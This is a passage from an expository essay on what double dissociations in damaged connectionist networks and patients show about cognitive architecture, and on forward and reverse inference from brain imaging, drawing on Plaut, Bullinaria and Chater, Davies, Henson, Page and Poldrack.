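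This happens because Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract words. The features of concrete words tend to occur together, so the clean-up pathway can use some of them to restore others. This lets it correct a concrete word when the direct pathway's initial output is poor. Abstract words have few features, so they depend more on the direct pathway producing accurate output.

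In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes this as a pair of complementary resource artefacts. Suppose each pathway has 10 units of capacity. Concrete words need 4 units from the direct pathway and 8 from the clean-up pathway, and abstract words need 8 and 4. Halving the capacity of the direct pathway leaves 5 units, enough for concrete words but not for abstract ones. Halving the capacity of the clean-up pathway has the opposite effect. The scores can cross because there are two resources, even though both kinds of word use both pathways.

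Plaut also found that damage to each pathway typically caused a different deficit, but random damage to either pathway could cause either deficit, depending on which connections it removed. Two lesions of the same size in the same pathway could therefore form a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that this variation is a problem for studies of single patients. If neuropsychologists choose patients because their deficits are striking, they may be choosing the extremes of a range of outcomes that one kind of damage produces by chance.

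### A network with fewer parts

Malharin and colleagues asked whether the same thing would happen in a network with less room for a division of labour. Their network has no hidden or clean-up units. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 semantic units, which all connect to one another. The vocabulary has 60 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, and the concrete words again tend to have more features.

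Malharin and colleagues trained ten versions of the network, each from different random starting weights. The networks learned concrete words faster than abstract ones, but after 25 passes through the vocabulary they were about equally good at both. At that point the researchers made ten copies of each network, to give 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random, in steps of 10 per cent. In one series of simulations they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, and in another the connections among the semantic units. They measured the error for each word as the Euclidean distance between the correct pattern of features and the pattern the network produced.

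| Network | Damaged connections | Usual result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut | Letters to hidden units | Abstract words worse | Concrete words worse in some runs |
| Plaut | Semantic units to clean-up units | Concrete words worse | Abstract words worse in some runs |
| Malharin and colleagues | Letters to semantic units | Abstract words worse | Concrete words worse in some networks at every level of damage |
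| Malharin and colleagues | Among semantic units | Concrete words worse | A few borderline cases at low levels of damage |

Damage to the letter connections therefore reproduced Plaut's result, but damage to the semantic connections did not. Malharin and colleagues tentatively suggest that concrete words share many features, which makes them harder to tell apart, and that the connections among semantic units come to specialise in separating them. If so, even this simple network developed a partial division of labour during training.

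Their criterion for a double dissociation is very lenient. It requires only that some networks have a larger error for concrete words and others a larger error for abstract words, by any amount. A network with average errors of 2.01 for abstract words and 2.00 for concrete words would count as having an abstract deficit, and another with the reverse would complete the double dissociation. By comparison, PW's scores differ by 54 percentage points and CAV's by 19. Davies discusses a stricter rule from Crawford and colleagues, which requires a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores even for a single dissociation.

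The criterion also gets easier to meet as the number of simulated patients grows. Suppose damage almost always harms abstract words more, and each damaged network has only a 2 per cent chance of a slightly larger error for concrete words. Among 100 networks, the chance of at least one exception is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

Comparing the two errors directly has a further problem. A network so damaged that all its semantic units were inactive would be at a distance of 4 from a concrete word with 16 features but only 3 from an abstract word with 9, because the distance is the square root of the number of missing features. It would seem to have a concrete deficit even though it had lost both words completely. This can't fully explain the results, because damage to the letter connections usually produced larger errors for abstract words. But it may exaggerate the concrete deficits. Comparing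 damaged networks with one another on each kind of word, as Shallice's version of the argument requires, would avoid the problem.

### The case that small networks mislead

Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995 that a fully distributed network, in which every unit contributes a little to every item, can show only single dissociations. They attributed the double dissociations that earlier modellers had found to networks so small that individual units acted as modules. Chater and another co-author had previously argued that double dissociations can occur in fully distributed systems.

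In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria explains the later argument with a network of 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. He trained it on regular items, which all follow one rule, and on irregular items, which follow none. Practice on one regular item improves performance on others. In a network that learns to read aloud, for example, practice on "dint" improves performance on "tint", while practice on "pint" makes it worse. The network therefore learns regular items sooner and more securely.

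Each of the network's output units adds up its inputs, and Bullinaria counts a unit as correctly "on" if the sum is above 2.2, which corresponds to an output above 0.9. Suppose the sum for a unit that should be on is 10 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network, each sum is made up of many small contributions, so removing half the connections at random roughly halves it. The sum for the regular item falls to 5, and the network still gets that item right. The sum for the irregular item falls to 2, and the network gets it wrong. More damage will eventually make the network fail on both, but it always fails on the irregular item first. Bullinaria and Chater found much the same order whether they removed hidden units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise to them.

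In a small network, the sum of 10 might consist of three contributions, 12, 9 and −11. Removing only the connection that contributes 12 leaves −2, so the network loses the regular item. Another lesion of the same size might destroy the irregular item instead, and the two results would together look like a double dissociation.

Bullinaria suggests a way to detect this problem, which is to divide each contribution by the total it belongs to:

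C = cⱼ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here cⱼ is the signal from hidden unit j multiplied by the weight of its connection to the output unit. In the example, C for the largest contribution is 12/10, or 1.2. If the network is properly distributed, nearly all these ratios are far below 1. In Bullinaria's network, many ratios were much larger than 1 with 30 hidden units, but very few were with 100. He estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

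He replies that he and Plaut agree about the facts. The direct and clean-up pathways contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, so damaging one has the opposite effect to damaging the other. They disagree only about whether to call the pathways modules. The pathways may well be separately modifiable, because damage to one leaves the connections of the other intact, but they are certainly not one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

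This addresses the difference between the pathways, but not Plaut's finding that random damage to one pathway could produce either deficit. The small number of hidden units is a plausible explanation for that finding, since only ten carry information from the letters to the semantic units.

It is also a plausible explanation for the results from Malharin and colleagues' network, although that network has thousands of connections. Its words have three or four letters, each represented by one unit, so a semantic unit receives at most four signals directly from a word's spelling. If 10 per cent of the connections are removed at random, a semantic unit that receives four such signals has a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of losing at least one. Each semantic unit can also receive signals from 112 other semantic units, so it depends much less on any one of those connections. Damage to the connections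 among semantic units produced less variation between networks and almost no exceptions to the concrete deficit, as Bullinaria and Chater's argument would predict.

### An exception from a larger network

Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular items appeared. Frequent items, like regular ones, are learned early and survive more damage. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, the advantages of frequency and regularity roughly balanced.

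A little damage then harmed mainly the regular items, and a lot harmed mainly the irregular ones. This pattern alone would be an ordinary resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections reduced the two scores at different rates, so by choosing suitable amounts of each, Bullinaria obtained scores that crossed. He regards this as a valid double dissociation in a fully distributed network.

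A similar balance could arise naturally in language. Bullinaria cites work by Hare and Elman showing that irregular words tend to disappear from a language or become regular unless people use them often. Regular and irregular words therefore differ systematically in frequency, so an experimenter who compares them may be comparing both regularity and frequency. The claim that large distributed networks show only single dissociations is safest when the items differ in just one property and the damage is of one kind.

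### What would settle the disagreement

The most direct test would be to enlarge the networks while keeping the words and the percentage of damage the same. If Bullinaria and Chater are right, the exceptions should become rarer and smaller until damage to each pathway produces only its typical deficit. If both deficits remain common and large, size is not the explanation. Plaut's network would need many more hidden and clean-up units. The network of Malharin and colleagues has no hidden units, so enlarging it would mean using many input units for each letter instead of one.

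A test that takes less computation is to shrink all the weights in the damaged pathway by the same fraction instead of removing connections at random. Bullinaria recommends this as an approximation to what random damage would do in a much larger network. Either test would need to require crossed scores and differences too large to be due to chance, which is a stricter criterion than the one Malharin and colleagues used.

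The answer would still apply only to fully distributed systems, and brains are not organised that way throughout. Damage to different parts of the visual cortex can leave one patient unable to see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but able to see at 15, and another patient with the reverse. Shallice, who gave this example, thought it made little sense to assign the two positions to separate subsystems, since they are places on a continuous map. Making the map larger wouldn't remove the double dissociation. Bullinaria accepts such cases because the cells on a map are specialised by position, so the system is not fully distributed.

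### Shared parts and backup strategies

Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* describes several counterexamples that come from everyday life rather than simulations. In one, a person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same system digests both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer that each food has its own. Two mental tasks could likewise use almost all the same parts and still dissociate completely, if each depended on one tiny part that the other did not need.

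This example shows that a double dissociation does not establish that two tasks depend on entirely separate systems, but it is compatible with a more cautious conclusion. According to Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, a double dissociation between recognising faces and recognising objects suggests that each system has at least one part that the other lacks. The two systems evidently share other parts, such as those for the early analysis of an image. Digestion fits this description, since something involved in the reaction to prawns is not involved in the reaction to peanuts.

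Other examples from Chater count against even the careful conclusion. In one, an athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin too often can still put the shot, and an athlete with blisters from putting the shot can still throw the javelin. Both sports use the whole hand, but they press on different areas of skin. As with Plaut's two pathways, every part contributes to both tasks, and the tasks differ only in the demands they place on each part.

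A double dissociation can appear even without unequal demands if people can switch to another way of doing a task. Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit, assuming that people normally do both with the right hand while standing.

| Injury | Writing on a blackboard | Picking fruit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right hand, standing | Right hand, standing |
| Right hand | Fails | Left hand, standing |
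| Legs | Right hand, sitting on a chair | Fails |

The injuries produce a perfect double dissociation, although healthy people use the right hand and the legs for both writing and picking fruit. This happens because people can compensate for each injury in only one of the tasks. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

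Cognitive neuropsychologists often assume that brain damage removes components but does not create new ones. Davies calls this subtractivity, following Max Coltheart, and points out that a backup strategy doesn't violate it, because the patient may be using intact components in a new way. The assumption therefore doesn't rule out Chater's example, but preventing the backup would. If the experimenter tied the person's left hand, an injury to the right hand would stop both tasks, and the dissociation would disappear. Researchers face a similar problem when they ablate a component of a transformer and other components make up for the loss.

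Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering cognitive structure. But he thinks even a single dissociation in patients can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

### Evidence without proof

Davies agrees that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules, but denies that cognitive neuropsychology ever depended on that implication. Teuber once wrote that double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" of specialised function, but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that it was logically insufficient. Davies argues that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, use inference to the best explanation, comparing the available theories and preferring the one that best explains the evidence. A counterexample shows that another explanation is possible, but not that it is equally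 good in a particular case.

Davies illustrates this with two patients who changed the study of memory. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. After surgeons removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer retain new events, though he could still repeat six digits. The theory could explain this, because long-term memory might also need something else that HM had lost. But it could not explain KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new pairs of words normally. Shallice told Warrington that the case was theoretically impossible when he first heard about it.

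KF's deficit was in the direction that the old theory ruled out, and this one case was the main reason support moved towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route. This fits both Chater's remark about single dissociations and Davies's account. It may also explain why abstract counterexamples have had limited influence on neuropsychologists, who are usually choosing between specific theories.

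Two patients, KT and WB, show a double dissociation in reading aloud. KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. According to the dual-route theory, readers have one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters to sounds by rule. The rule-based route can read the invented word "slint" but makes "pint" rhyme with "mint", while the look-up route can read "pint" but not "slint". On this theory, KT had damage to the look-up route and WB to the rule-based route.

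Seidenberg and McClelland challenged this theory in 1989 with a single network that learned to pronounce more than 97 per cent of its 2,897 training words, both regular and irregular. It was worse than people at reading invented words, but a later network by Plaut and colleagues largely corrected this. One route can therefore do what the dual-route theory had assigned to two. Damaged single-route networks can also reproduce KT's pattern, since they lose irregular words first. But Bullinaria reports that they cannot produce WB's pattern, so WB is the sort of patient whose single dissociation Chater considers informative.

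The network theorists' wider theory also has a second route, which passes through meaning. On their account, the direct route may never fully learn some irregular words because the route through meaning handles them, so damage to the route through meaning makes those words harder to read. Both theories therefore have two routes, but in the network theory the direct route reads irregular words as well as regular and invented ones. KT and WB do not settle what the routes do, but Davies thinks it is enough that such patients can shift the balance of support between theories.

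In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Machery argues that dissociations provide a sounder basis for inference than the reasoning from function to structure that is common in cognitive neuroscience. His claim is compatible with all the counterexamples, since one form of inference can be fallible and still be better than another. Chater warns that his objections also apply to brain imaging. Two tasks may activate different areas most strongly and still share nearly all their machinery, or use all the same parts to different degrees.

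## What can internal activity show that performance cannot?

An experimenter could not tell from recognition and recall scores whether the sealed box contained one process or two, because both scores depended only on the total strength of a word. The experimenter would have a better chance with two sensors inside the box, one recording the output of A and the other the output of B. Between a blurred word shown five times and a sharp word shown once, A's reading rises from 0 to 2 while B's falls from 1 to 0. Between a blurred word shown once and a sharp word shown five times, both readings rise, A's from 0 to 2 and B's from 0 to 1. This pattern is a reversed association, which counts against a single process.

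Brain scanners take many measurements at once. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, argues that this is an advantage over behaviour, because people have to reduce everything they retrieve from memory to a single answer, such as "old" or "new". His method, forward inference, starts from two theories that disagree about whether two conditions involve different processes. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, this is evidence for the theory on which the processes differ.

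Forward inference relies on one assumption about how processes map onto the brain, which is that a process does not change regions between conditions of the same experiment. If a single memory process ran in the left hemisphere for words and in the right for pictures, the activity patterns would differ even though the process was the same. Researchers don't need to know what any region does, or to assume that a region does only one thing. Henson writes that, in the extreme case, it doesn't even matter which regions differ.

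### Differences of degree and differences of kind

A single process that works harder in one condition will also change brain activity, so Henson sets out criteria for a qualitative difference, not just a quantitative one. The criteria involve two regions, two conditions of interest and a baseline. The following invented signals show why he needs more than one criterion.

| Pattern | Region 1: baseline, condition 1, condition 2 | Region 2: baseline, condition 1, condition 2 | Could one process produce it? |
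|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite changes | 0, 1, 2 | 0, −1, −2 | Yes |
| Unequal increases | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 3 | Yes, if the regions convert neural activity into signal differently |
| Shared increase with a crossover | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 3 | No |

Henson requires at least a statistical interaction between region and condition, meaning that the change from condition 1 to condition 2 differs between the regions. All three patterns meet this requirement. It isn't enough for region 1 to pass a significance threshold in one condition and region 2 in the other, because a region can miss the threshold and still be active.

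An interaction alone doesn't rule out a single process, because one process might produce the pattern of opposite changes by exciting region 1 and inhibiting region 2. Henson therefore also requires both regions to change in the same direction from the baseline in at least one condition. This also rules out trivial interactions in which one of the "regions" is a fluid-filled cavity that never responds.

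The unequal increases meet both requirements, but they count as a qualitative difference only if neural activity produces the BOLD signal in the same way in both regions. Suppose a single process has outputs of 0, 1 and 2, and the signal is always twice the output in region 1 but starts to level off in region 2. That process then accounts for all six numbers. A crossover rules this out. Together with the shared increase, it forms a reversed association, so the only assumption needed about measurement is that each region's signal is a monotonic function of the output. Henson observed in 2006 that few imaging studies had reported enough tests to meet these criteria.

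### Remembering and knowing

Henson's main example comes from recognition memory. People study a list of words and later judge whether each word in a longer list is old or new. For each word they judge old, they answer "Remember" if they can recall some detail of seeing it and "Know" if it only seems familiar. According to dual-process theories, people can draw on two kinds of memory, recollection of details and a feeling of familiarity. According to single-process theories, each word has one memory strength, and people answer "Remember" if it is above a higher cut-off, "new" if it is below a lower one, and "Know" if it is between the two. Several manipulations affect Remember and Know answers differently, but a single-process model can explain those differences.

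In 1999 Henson and colleagues scanned 11 healthy volunteers as they made these judgements. The posterior cingulate, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain, was more active for Remember answers than for Know answers. A region at the side of the right frontal lobe was more active for Know than for Remember. This interaction between region and type of answer was significant. Henson adds that both regions were more active for either type of answer than for new words that people correctly rejected. He concluded that the result appeared to favour dual-process theories.

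The strength of that conclusion depends on whether one kind of answer raised activity in both regions. *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (Page, 2006) discusses Henson's earlier account of the experiment, which paired the frontal region with one in the left parietal lobe. The parietal region responded strongly to remembered words and more weakly to both known and new words. The frontal region responded most to known words, less to new words and least to remembered ones. A single quantity could produce both patterns if it were lowest for remembered words, higher for new words and highest for known words. As this quantity increased, the frontal signal would rise, while the parietal signal would fall and then level off.

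That quantity might be the difficulty of deciding how to answer. It can't be memory strength, because new words should have the least of that. Henson and colleagues similarly suspected that activity in the frontal region reflected checking, since people may check their memory more carefully before answering when a word seems familiar but brings back no details. In a second experiment, published in 2000, they asked people to call each word old or new and to say whether they were confident. If frontal activity reflected memory strength, it should have changed steadily from confident "new" answers through the two kinds of unsure answer to confident "old" ones. If it reflected checking, it should have been highest for unsure answers, whether "old" or "new".

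It was highest for unsure answers, while the posterior cingulate was most active for confident "old" ones. A theory with a single scale of memory strength can explain both experiments if people make an extra check when a word's strength is close to a cut-off.

The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart cited this reinterpretation as a reason to doubt that the first experiment had distinguished the theories. Henson (2006) replied in *What has (neuro)psychology told us about the mind (so far)?* that the modified theory still has two processes, although only one is specific to memory. The experiments therefore counted against the claim that Remember and Know answers differ only in memory strength, but they did not show that there are two kinds of memory.

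Henson thinks later experiments do support two kinds of memory. In these experiments, familiarity reduced activity in the perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and factors that affect decisions, such as confidence, did not seem to influence the reduction. Recollection increased activity in the hippocampus, the posterior cingulate and part of the parietal lobe. Page objects that, as far as he can tell, these results no longer show the crossover, because remembered and known words are both familiar. One region might respond to any word above the lower cut-off, and another only to words above the higher one. That would produce an interaction, but both signals would still rise or fall steadily with a single memory strength.

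The same alternative explanation applies to a result in *Recollection, familiarity, and content-sensitivity in lateral parietal cortex*. Researchers looked for voxels that were more active for Remember answers than for answers that expressed four levels of confidence, and excluded voxels whose activity rose with confidence. They found an effect in the left angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe. This region may respond to recollection, but a region that responds only to the strongest memories would show the same effect.

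### One score compared with two regions

Pinel, Dehaene and colleagues (2001), in *Modulation of parietal activation by semantic distance in a number comparison task*, measured reaction times and brain activity while people compared numbers. The format of the numbers (numerals or words) and the distance between them had additive effects on reaction time. One process could produce these effects, so reaction times did not show whether identifying a number and judging its size were separate processes. In the brain recordings, the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was more active for numerals than for number words. Activity along the intraparietal sulci, grooves in the parietal lobes, varied with distance but not with format.

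The invented signals below have this form, and the reaction times are the ones from the earlier example.

| Format | Distance from target | Reaction time | Fusiform signal | Intraparietal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral | Far | 450 ms | 6 | 2 |
| Numeral | Close | 500 ms | 6 | 5 |
| Word | Far | 510 ms | 3 | 2 |
| Word | Close | 560 ms | 3 | 5 |

Suppose that item difficulty alone determines all three measures and increases down the table. Reaction time rises with difficulty, and the fusiform signal could fall with it, staying level for numerals and then dropping sharply for words. But the intraparietal signal goes from 2 to 5, back to 2 and up to 5 again, so it can't always rise or always fall with difficulty. Reordering the conditions doesn't help, because both signals are higher for close numerals than for far words but differ in opposite directions between far numerals and close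 words. Henson therefore regards the brain data, but not the reaction times alone, as evidence against a single process.

This leaves open what the processes are. Pinel and colleagues interpret the intraparietal activity as a representation of quantity that both formats share. Göbel, Johansen-Berg and colleagues, in *Response-selection-related parietal activation during number comparison*, suggest that the effect of distance might instead come from response selection. People take longer to respond when the numbers are close, and activity in the same area has also been related to attention and to choosing a response.

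General slowness is a less plausible explanation, because number words also slowed people down without affecting these parietal regions. Critics often object that one condition is simply harder than another. Henson argues that this objection has little force unless the critic says what makes the condition harder and how an experimenter could vary that separately from the process of interest. The proposal about response selection meets this standard.

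### Inferring a process from an active region

Forward inference can suggest that two conditions involve different processes, but it doesn't name them. Researchers who conclude from intraparietal activity that people were thinking about quantity are using reverse inference, which Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, defines as inferring a cognitive process from the activation of a region. The inference isn't deductively valid. Even if thinking about quantity always activates the region, something else may activate it too. But activity can still make the process more probable, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

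P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

P(process) is the prior, the probability that the process was engaged before researchers take the activity into account. P(activity) is the probability of finding the region active for any reason:

P(activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)

Suppose the prior probability of the process is 0.5, and the region is active in 80 per cent of cases in which the process occurs and 40 per cent of cases in which it doesn't. Given activity, its probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67. If the region is active in only 10 per cent of cases without the process, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89.

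| Prior | Active if the process occurs | Active if it doesn't | Probability of the process, given activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

A region that always responds when the process occurs but often responds without it (third row) is a worse indicator than one that sometimes misses the process but seldom responds without it (fourth row). If the process was improbable to begin with, it can remain less likely than not even after a selective region responds (last row). The same calculation applies to a unit in an artificial network. If a unit is active for every sentence about Paris and for half of all other sentences, its activity is weak evidence that a sentence is about Paris.

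Poldrack estimated these rates for Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with language, from a database of published imaging results. Activity there added only limited evidence that people were using language. *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* gives examples of looser reasoning from reports about American politicians. People who disliked John Edwards, for instance, showed increased insula activity when they saw his picture, which the writers took as evidence of disgust. To support that conclusion, they would need to estimate how often the insula is active when people are not disgusted.

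Reverse inference is stronger where many experiments have established what distinguishes two regions. *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* defends it with the example of prefrontal cortex, where processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings consistently produce activity in different places. Henson also thinks researchers need reverse inference, because dissociations alone can only divide processes further, whereas activity in the same region during two very different tasks may suggest a shared process. For this inference to be unambiguous, he says, processes would have to map one-to-one onto regions or networks, which is a stricter mapping than forward inference needs.

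### Subtracting one task from another

Researchers also try to isolate a process by subtracting the activity in one task from the activity in another, much as Donders subtracted reaction times. For example, to find which activity belongs to speaking, they might take the activity recorded while people look at words and say them aloud, and subtract the activity recorded while people look at words silently.

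| Region | Looking | Looking and speaking, no feedback | Looking and speaking, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Speech | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If information flows only from the visual region to the speech region, the subtraction leaves 3 units in the speech region and nothing in the visual one. If the speech region also sends signals back, the subtraction leaves 2 units in the visual region, which researchers might wrongly attribute to speaking. The same error could occur without feedback if people look at words more carefully when they have to say them.

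Subtraction therefore isolates an operation only if adding that operation leaves the others unchanged. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. It is a claim about the architecture, so a researcher who relies on subtraction assumes part of what the experiment was supposed to reveal.

Experimenters can partly test pure insertion by varying a second factor. In the example, they could show sharp and blurred words in both tasks. If blurring raises the visual signal by 1 unit when people only look and by 3 units when they also speak, speaking has evidently changed visual processing. Equal effects would support pure insertion but not prove it, since feedback might add the same amount to sharp and blurred words.

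Forward inference depends on a version of the same assumption. Henson gives the example of people who press one finger for "Remember" and another for "Know". The two answers would then differ in movement as well as memory, so the experimenter should swap the fingers for half the participants. Van Orden and Paap, two critics of brain imaging, argue that such controls can't succeed because every component affects every other, so any manipulation spreads through the whole system. Henson takes this seriously but points out that a living cell also has many interacting parts, and that biologists began to understand cells by isolating those parts.

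### Page's objections to forward inference

Page doubts that imaging can help to choose between cognitive theories at all. In one of his arguments, he considers a low tone and a high tone, which activate different places on the strip of auditory cortex that codes the frequency of sounds. Forward inference therefore suggests two processes, yet it seems natural to say that the brain is detecting frequency in both cases. Any two stimuli that people can tell apart must affect their brains differently, so Page argues that a sufficiently precise scanner would force researchers to postulate a new process for every such pair.

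Henson replies that the number of processes depends on the level of description. Page thinks this makes the scan irrelevant, because if detecting low tones and detecting high tones are different processes by definition, we don't need a scan to establish that. He accepts that scanning might distinguish a theory with neurons tuned to different frequencies from one in which a single group of neurons responds more as pitch rises. But those are theories about neurons, and most cognitive theories aren't that detailed.

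The same problem arises with familiarity as with tones. Kafkas, Migo and colleagues (2016), in *Material Specificity Drives Medial Temporal Lobe Familiarity But Not Hippocampal Recollection*, found that perirhinal cortex responded selectively to familiar objects, while the amygdala responded only to familiar faces. If familiarity is one process, it uses different brain regions for different materials, and the central assumption of forward inference is false in this case. The assumption could still hold if familiarity for objects and familiarity for faces are separate processes, but a dual-process theory of memory would then need more than two processes.

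Henson was asked whether different activity for pictures of Chinese and Japanese food would imply a module for each cuisine. He answered that he might at first infer two modules, but would then run experiments to test whether the difference came from the colours or shapes in the pictures, or from the sugar and salt that people associate with the food. This answer reasonably defends the method as a way to generate hypotheses, but it also implies that a single qualitative difference establishes very little about which processes a theory should include.

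Page also objects that some activity may be a by-product. Researchers have disagreed about whether people need to retrieve the meaning of a numeral to say it aloud. If a region that represents quantity becomes active during the task, people may be retrieving the meaning automatically without using it, so such results can't rule out the theory that meaning is unnecessary. Similarly, hearing "run" may activate areas involved in movement, and hearing "rough" areas involved in touch, but psychologists wouldn't conclude that people look up the two words by different processes.

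The BOLD signal makes it hard to rule out that a region's activity is a by-product. Page cites Logothetis and colleagues, who recorded the signal and neural activity at the same time and concluded that the signal mainly reflects a region's inputs and local processing, not its output. A region may therefore appear active even if it sends nothing to the rest of the brain, and suppression by other regions may itself make it appear active.

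In the example of "run" and "rough", forward inference would correctly detect that some process differs, but it would be a mistake to assume that this is the process the theories are about. Henson therefore gives more weight to a difference in activity when damage to the same regions, or magnetic stimulation of them, impairs the behaviour being studied.

Page's most general objection is that cognitive theories usually predict nothing about location. He imagines receiving a spreadsheet that lists the stages of speaking a word in one column and the brain region responsible for each in another. The next day the sender sends a corrected version because the columns were misaligned. From this correction, nobody would learn anything new about how people produce words.

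This is a good argument against treating a map of the brain as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't apply directly to forward inference. Forward inference depends on whether the pattern of activity differs between conditions, not on the names of the regions. A single-process theory only has to predict that its process stays in the same place during the experiment. Page would answer that the theory doesn't predict this either. If two regions differ in activity but behaviour shows no sign of two processes, he thinks researchers may have found good evidence that one process can run in two regions.

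Henson admits that imaging data alone may never confirm the assumption. In *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?*, he treats it as a working hypothesis to be judged by the success of the whole field, much like the neuropsychologists' assumption that damage only removes components.

### Is behaviour enough?

Coltheart goes further than Page. In a passage that McGeer (2007) quotes in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, he compares the mind to software and argues that no amount of knowledge about a computer's hardware would reveal anything serious about the program it runs. On his view, facts about brain activity can neither confirm nor refute a model of how people process information, so psychologists should rely on behaviour.

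McGeer accepts that it can be very hard to work out what a system does from its physical workings alone, but she replies that this is a reason to study behaviour too, not to ignore the brain. Several theories may fit the same behaviour, because many sequences of operations can accomplish the same task and a theorist can often keep a favoured architecture by changing the account of how damage affected it.

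She illustrates this with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that severely impairs spatial and numerical skills. People with the syndrome score in the normal range on many standard face recognition tests, whereas autistic people have difficulty with several kinds of face task. Some psychologists concluded that people with Williams syndrome develop a normal module for faces despite their other impairments. Electrical recordings of brain activity did not fit this conclusion. In most people, the right hemisphere gradually specialises in upright human faces, but adults with Williams syndrome showed less of this specialisation, as autistic people do.

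More detailed behavioural tests also found differences. Most people recognise a face largely from the arrangement of its features, and turning it upside down makes recognition much harder. This affects people with Williams syndrome less, and they do poorly on tasks that depend on the arrangement. They seem to reach normal scores by relying more on individual features, perhaps helped by an unusually strong interest in faces.

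The case shows that a normal score doesn't guarantee a normal process. It gives less support to the claim that psychologists needed brain recordings to find this out, because some of the behavioural studies that McGeer cites date from 1997 and 1999, before the electrical recordings from 2000 and 2001. The recordings made the standard tests look less trustworthy, but finer behavioural measures could have done so too.

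Coltheart also made a more limited claim, that imaging had not yet distinguished between any competing psychological theories, though he thought some behavioural results had. One such result came from four patients who had lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but could still read irregular words aloud, which suggested that reading such words doesn't require knowing their meanings. Henson responded with data from 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. The more severe the loss, the worse they read irregular words. Three of these patients initially read such words normally but got worse as the disease progressed. Henson argued that a single result, whether from behaviour or the brain, rarely settles a dispute between theories.

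### Differences that arise upstream

Even a clear reversed association between two regions doesn't show that they perform different processes. Henson explains this with a small network in which processes A and B both receive information about the contrast of an image. A sends its output to site 1 and B to site 2. Both sites perform the same process, C, which in this numerical version doubles its input.

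| Contrast | Output of A | Output of B | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| High | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Activity rises at both sites from low to medium contrast, but from medium to high it rises at site 1 and falls at site 2. An experimenter who recorded only these sites might conclude that they perform different processes, although the difference arises earlier, in A and B. Process C runs at both sites in every condition, so the example doesn't depend on a process moving between regions.

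If signals travel in only one direction, the experimenter can conclude that there are at least two different processes at the sites or upstream of them. Recordings from A and B would narrow down where these processes occur, but a scanner may not detect the relevant activity there. Similarly, if two factors selectively affect different periods of an electrical recording, the processes responsible may have occurred during those periods or before them.

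Researchers are in a better position when they study how a transformer computes the probabilities for one next token, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones and they can record every activation. If two attention heads in the tenth layer respond differently to a change in the text, researchers can check whether the vectors that enter that layer already differ. Once the model generates several tokens, its output becomes part of its input, so they also have to consider what it computed for earlier tokens.

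The brain's extensive feedback makes the problem worse. If C also influences A and B, a difference at the two sites could come from any processes whose effects can reach them. Henson concludes that even recordings from every relevant region would then fail to locate the separate processes. The reversed association would still be evidence that the manipulation affects more than one process somewhere in the network. To find out where, he suggests building explicit models with different connections and comparing how well they fit the data.

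## Why do behaviour and internal measurements sometimes disagree?

Psychologists often record brain activity and reaction times in the same experiment. Wilkinson and Halligan (2004), in *The relevance of behavioural measures for functional-imaging studies of cognition*, point out that brain activity can change significantly while behaviour stays the same. They ask whether the change in activity can then inform a theory of cognition without support from behaviour.

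*Functional neuroimaging of psychiatric disorders* describes two cases in which brain scans and behaviour seemed to disagree. Blackwood and colleagues found differences in brain activity between patients and healthy people whose behaviour was largely indistinguishable. Werring and colleagues scanned people who reported problems with their sight although clinical tests found nothing wrong, and the scans suggested an abnormality. These scans conflicted with the tests but agreed with the people's own reports, which are also behaviour. An apparent conflict between brain and behaviour may therefore mean only that the experimenter measured the wrong behaviour.

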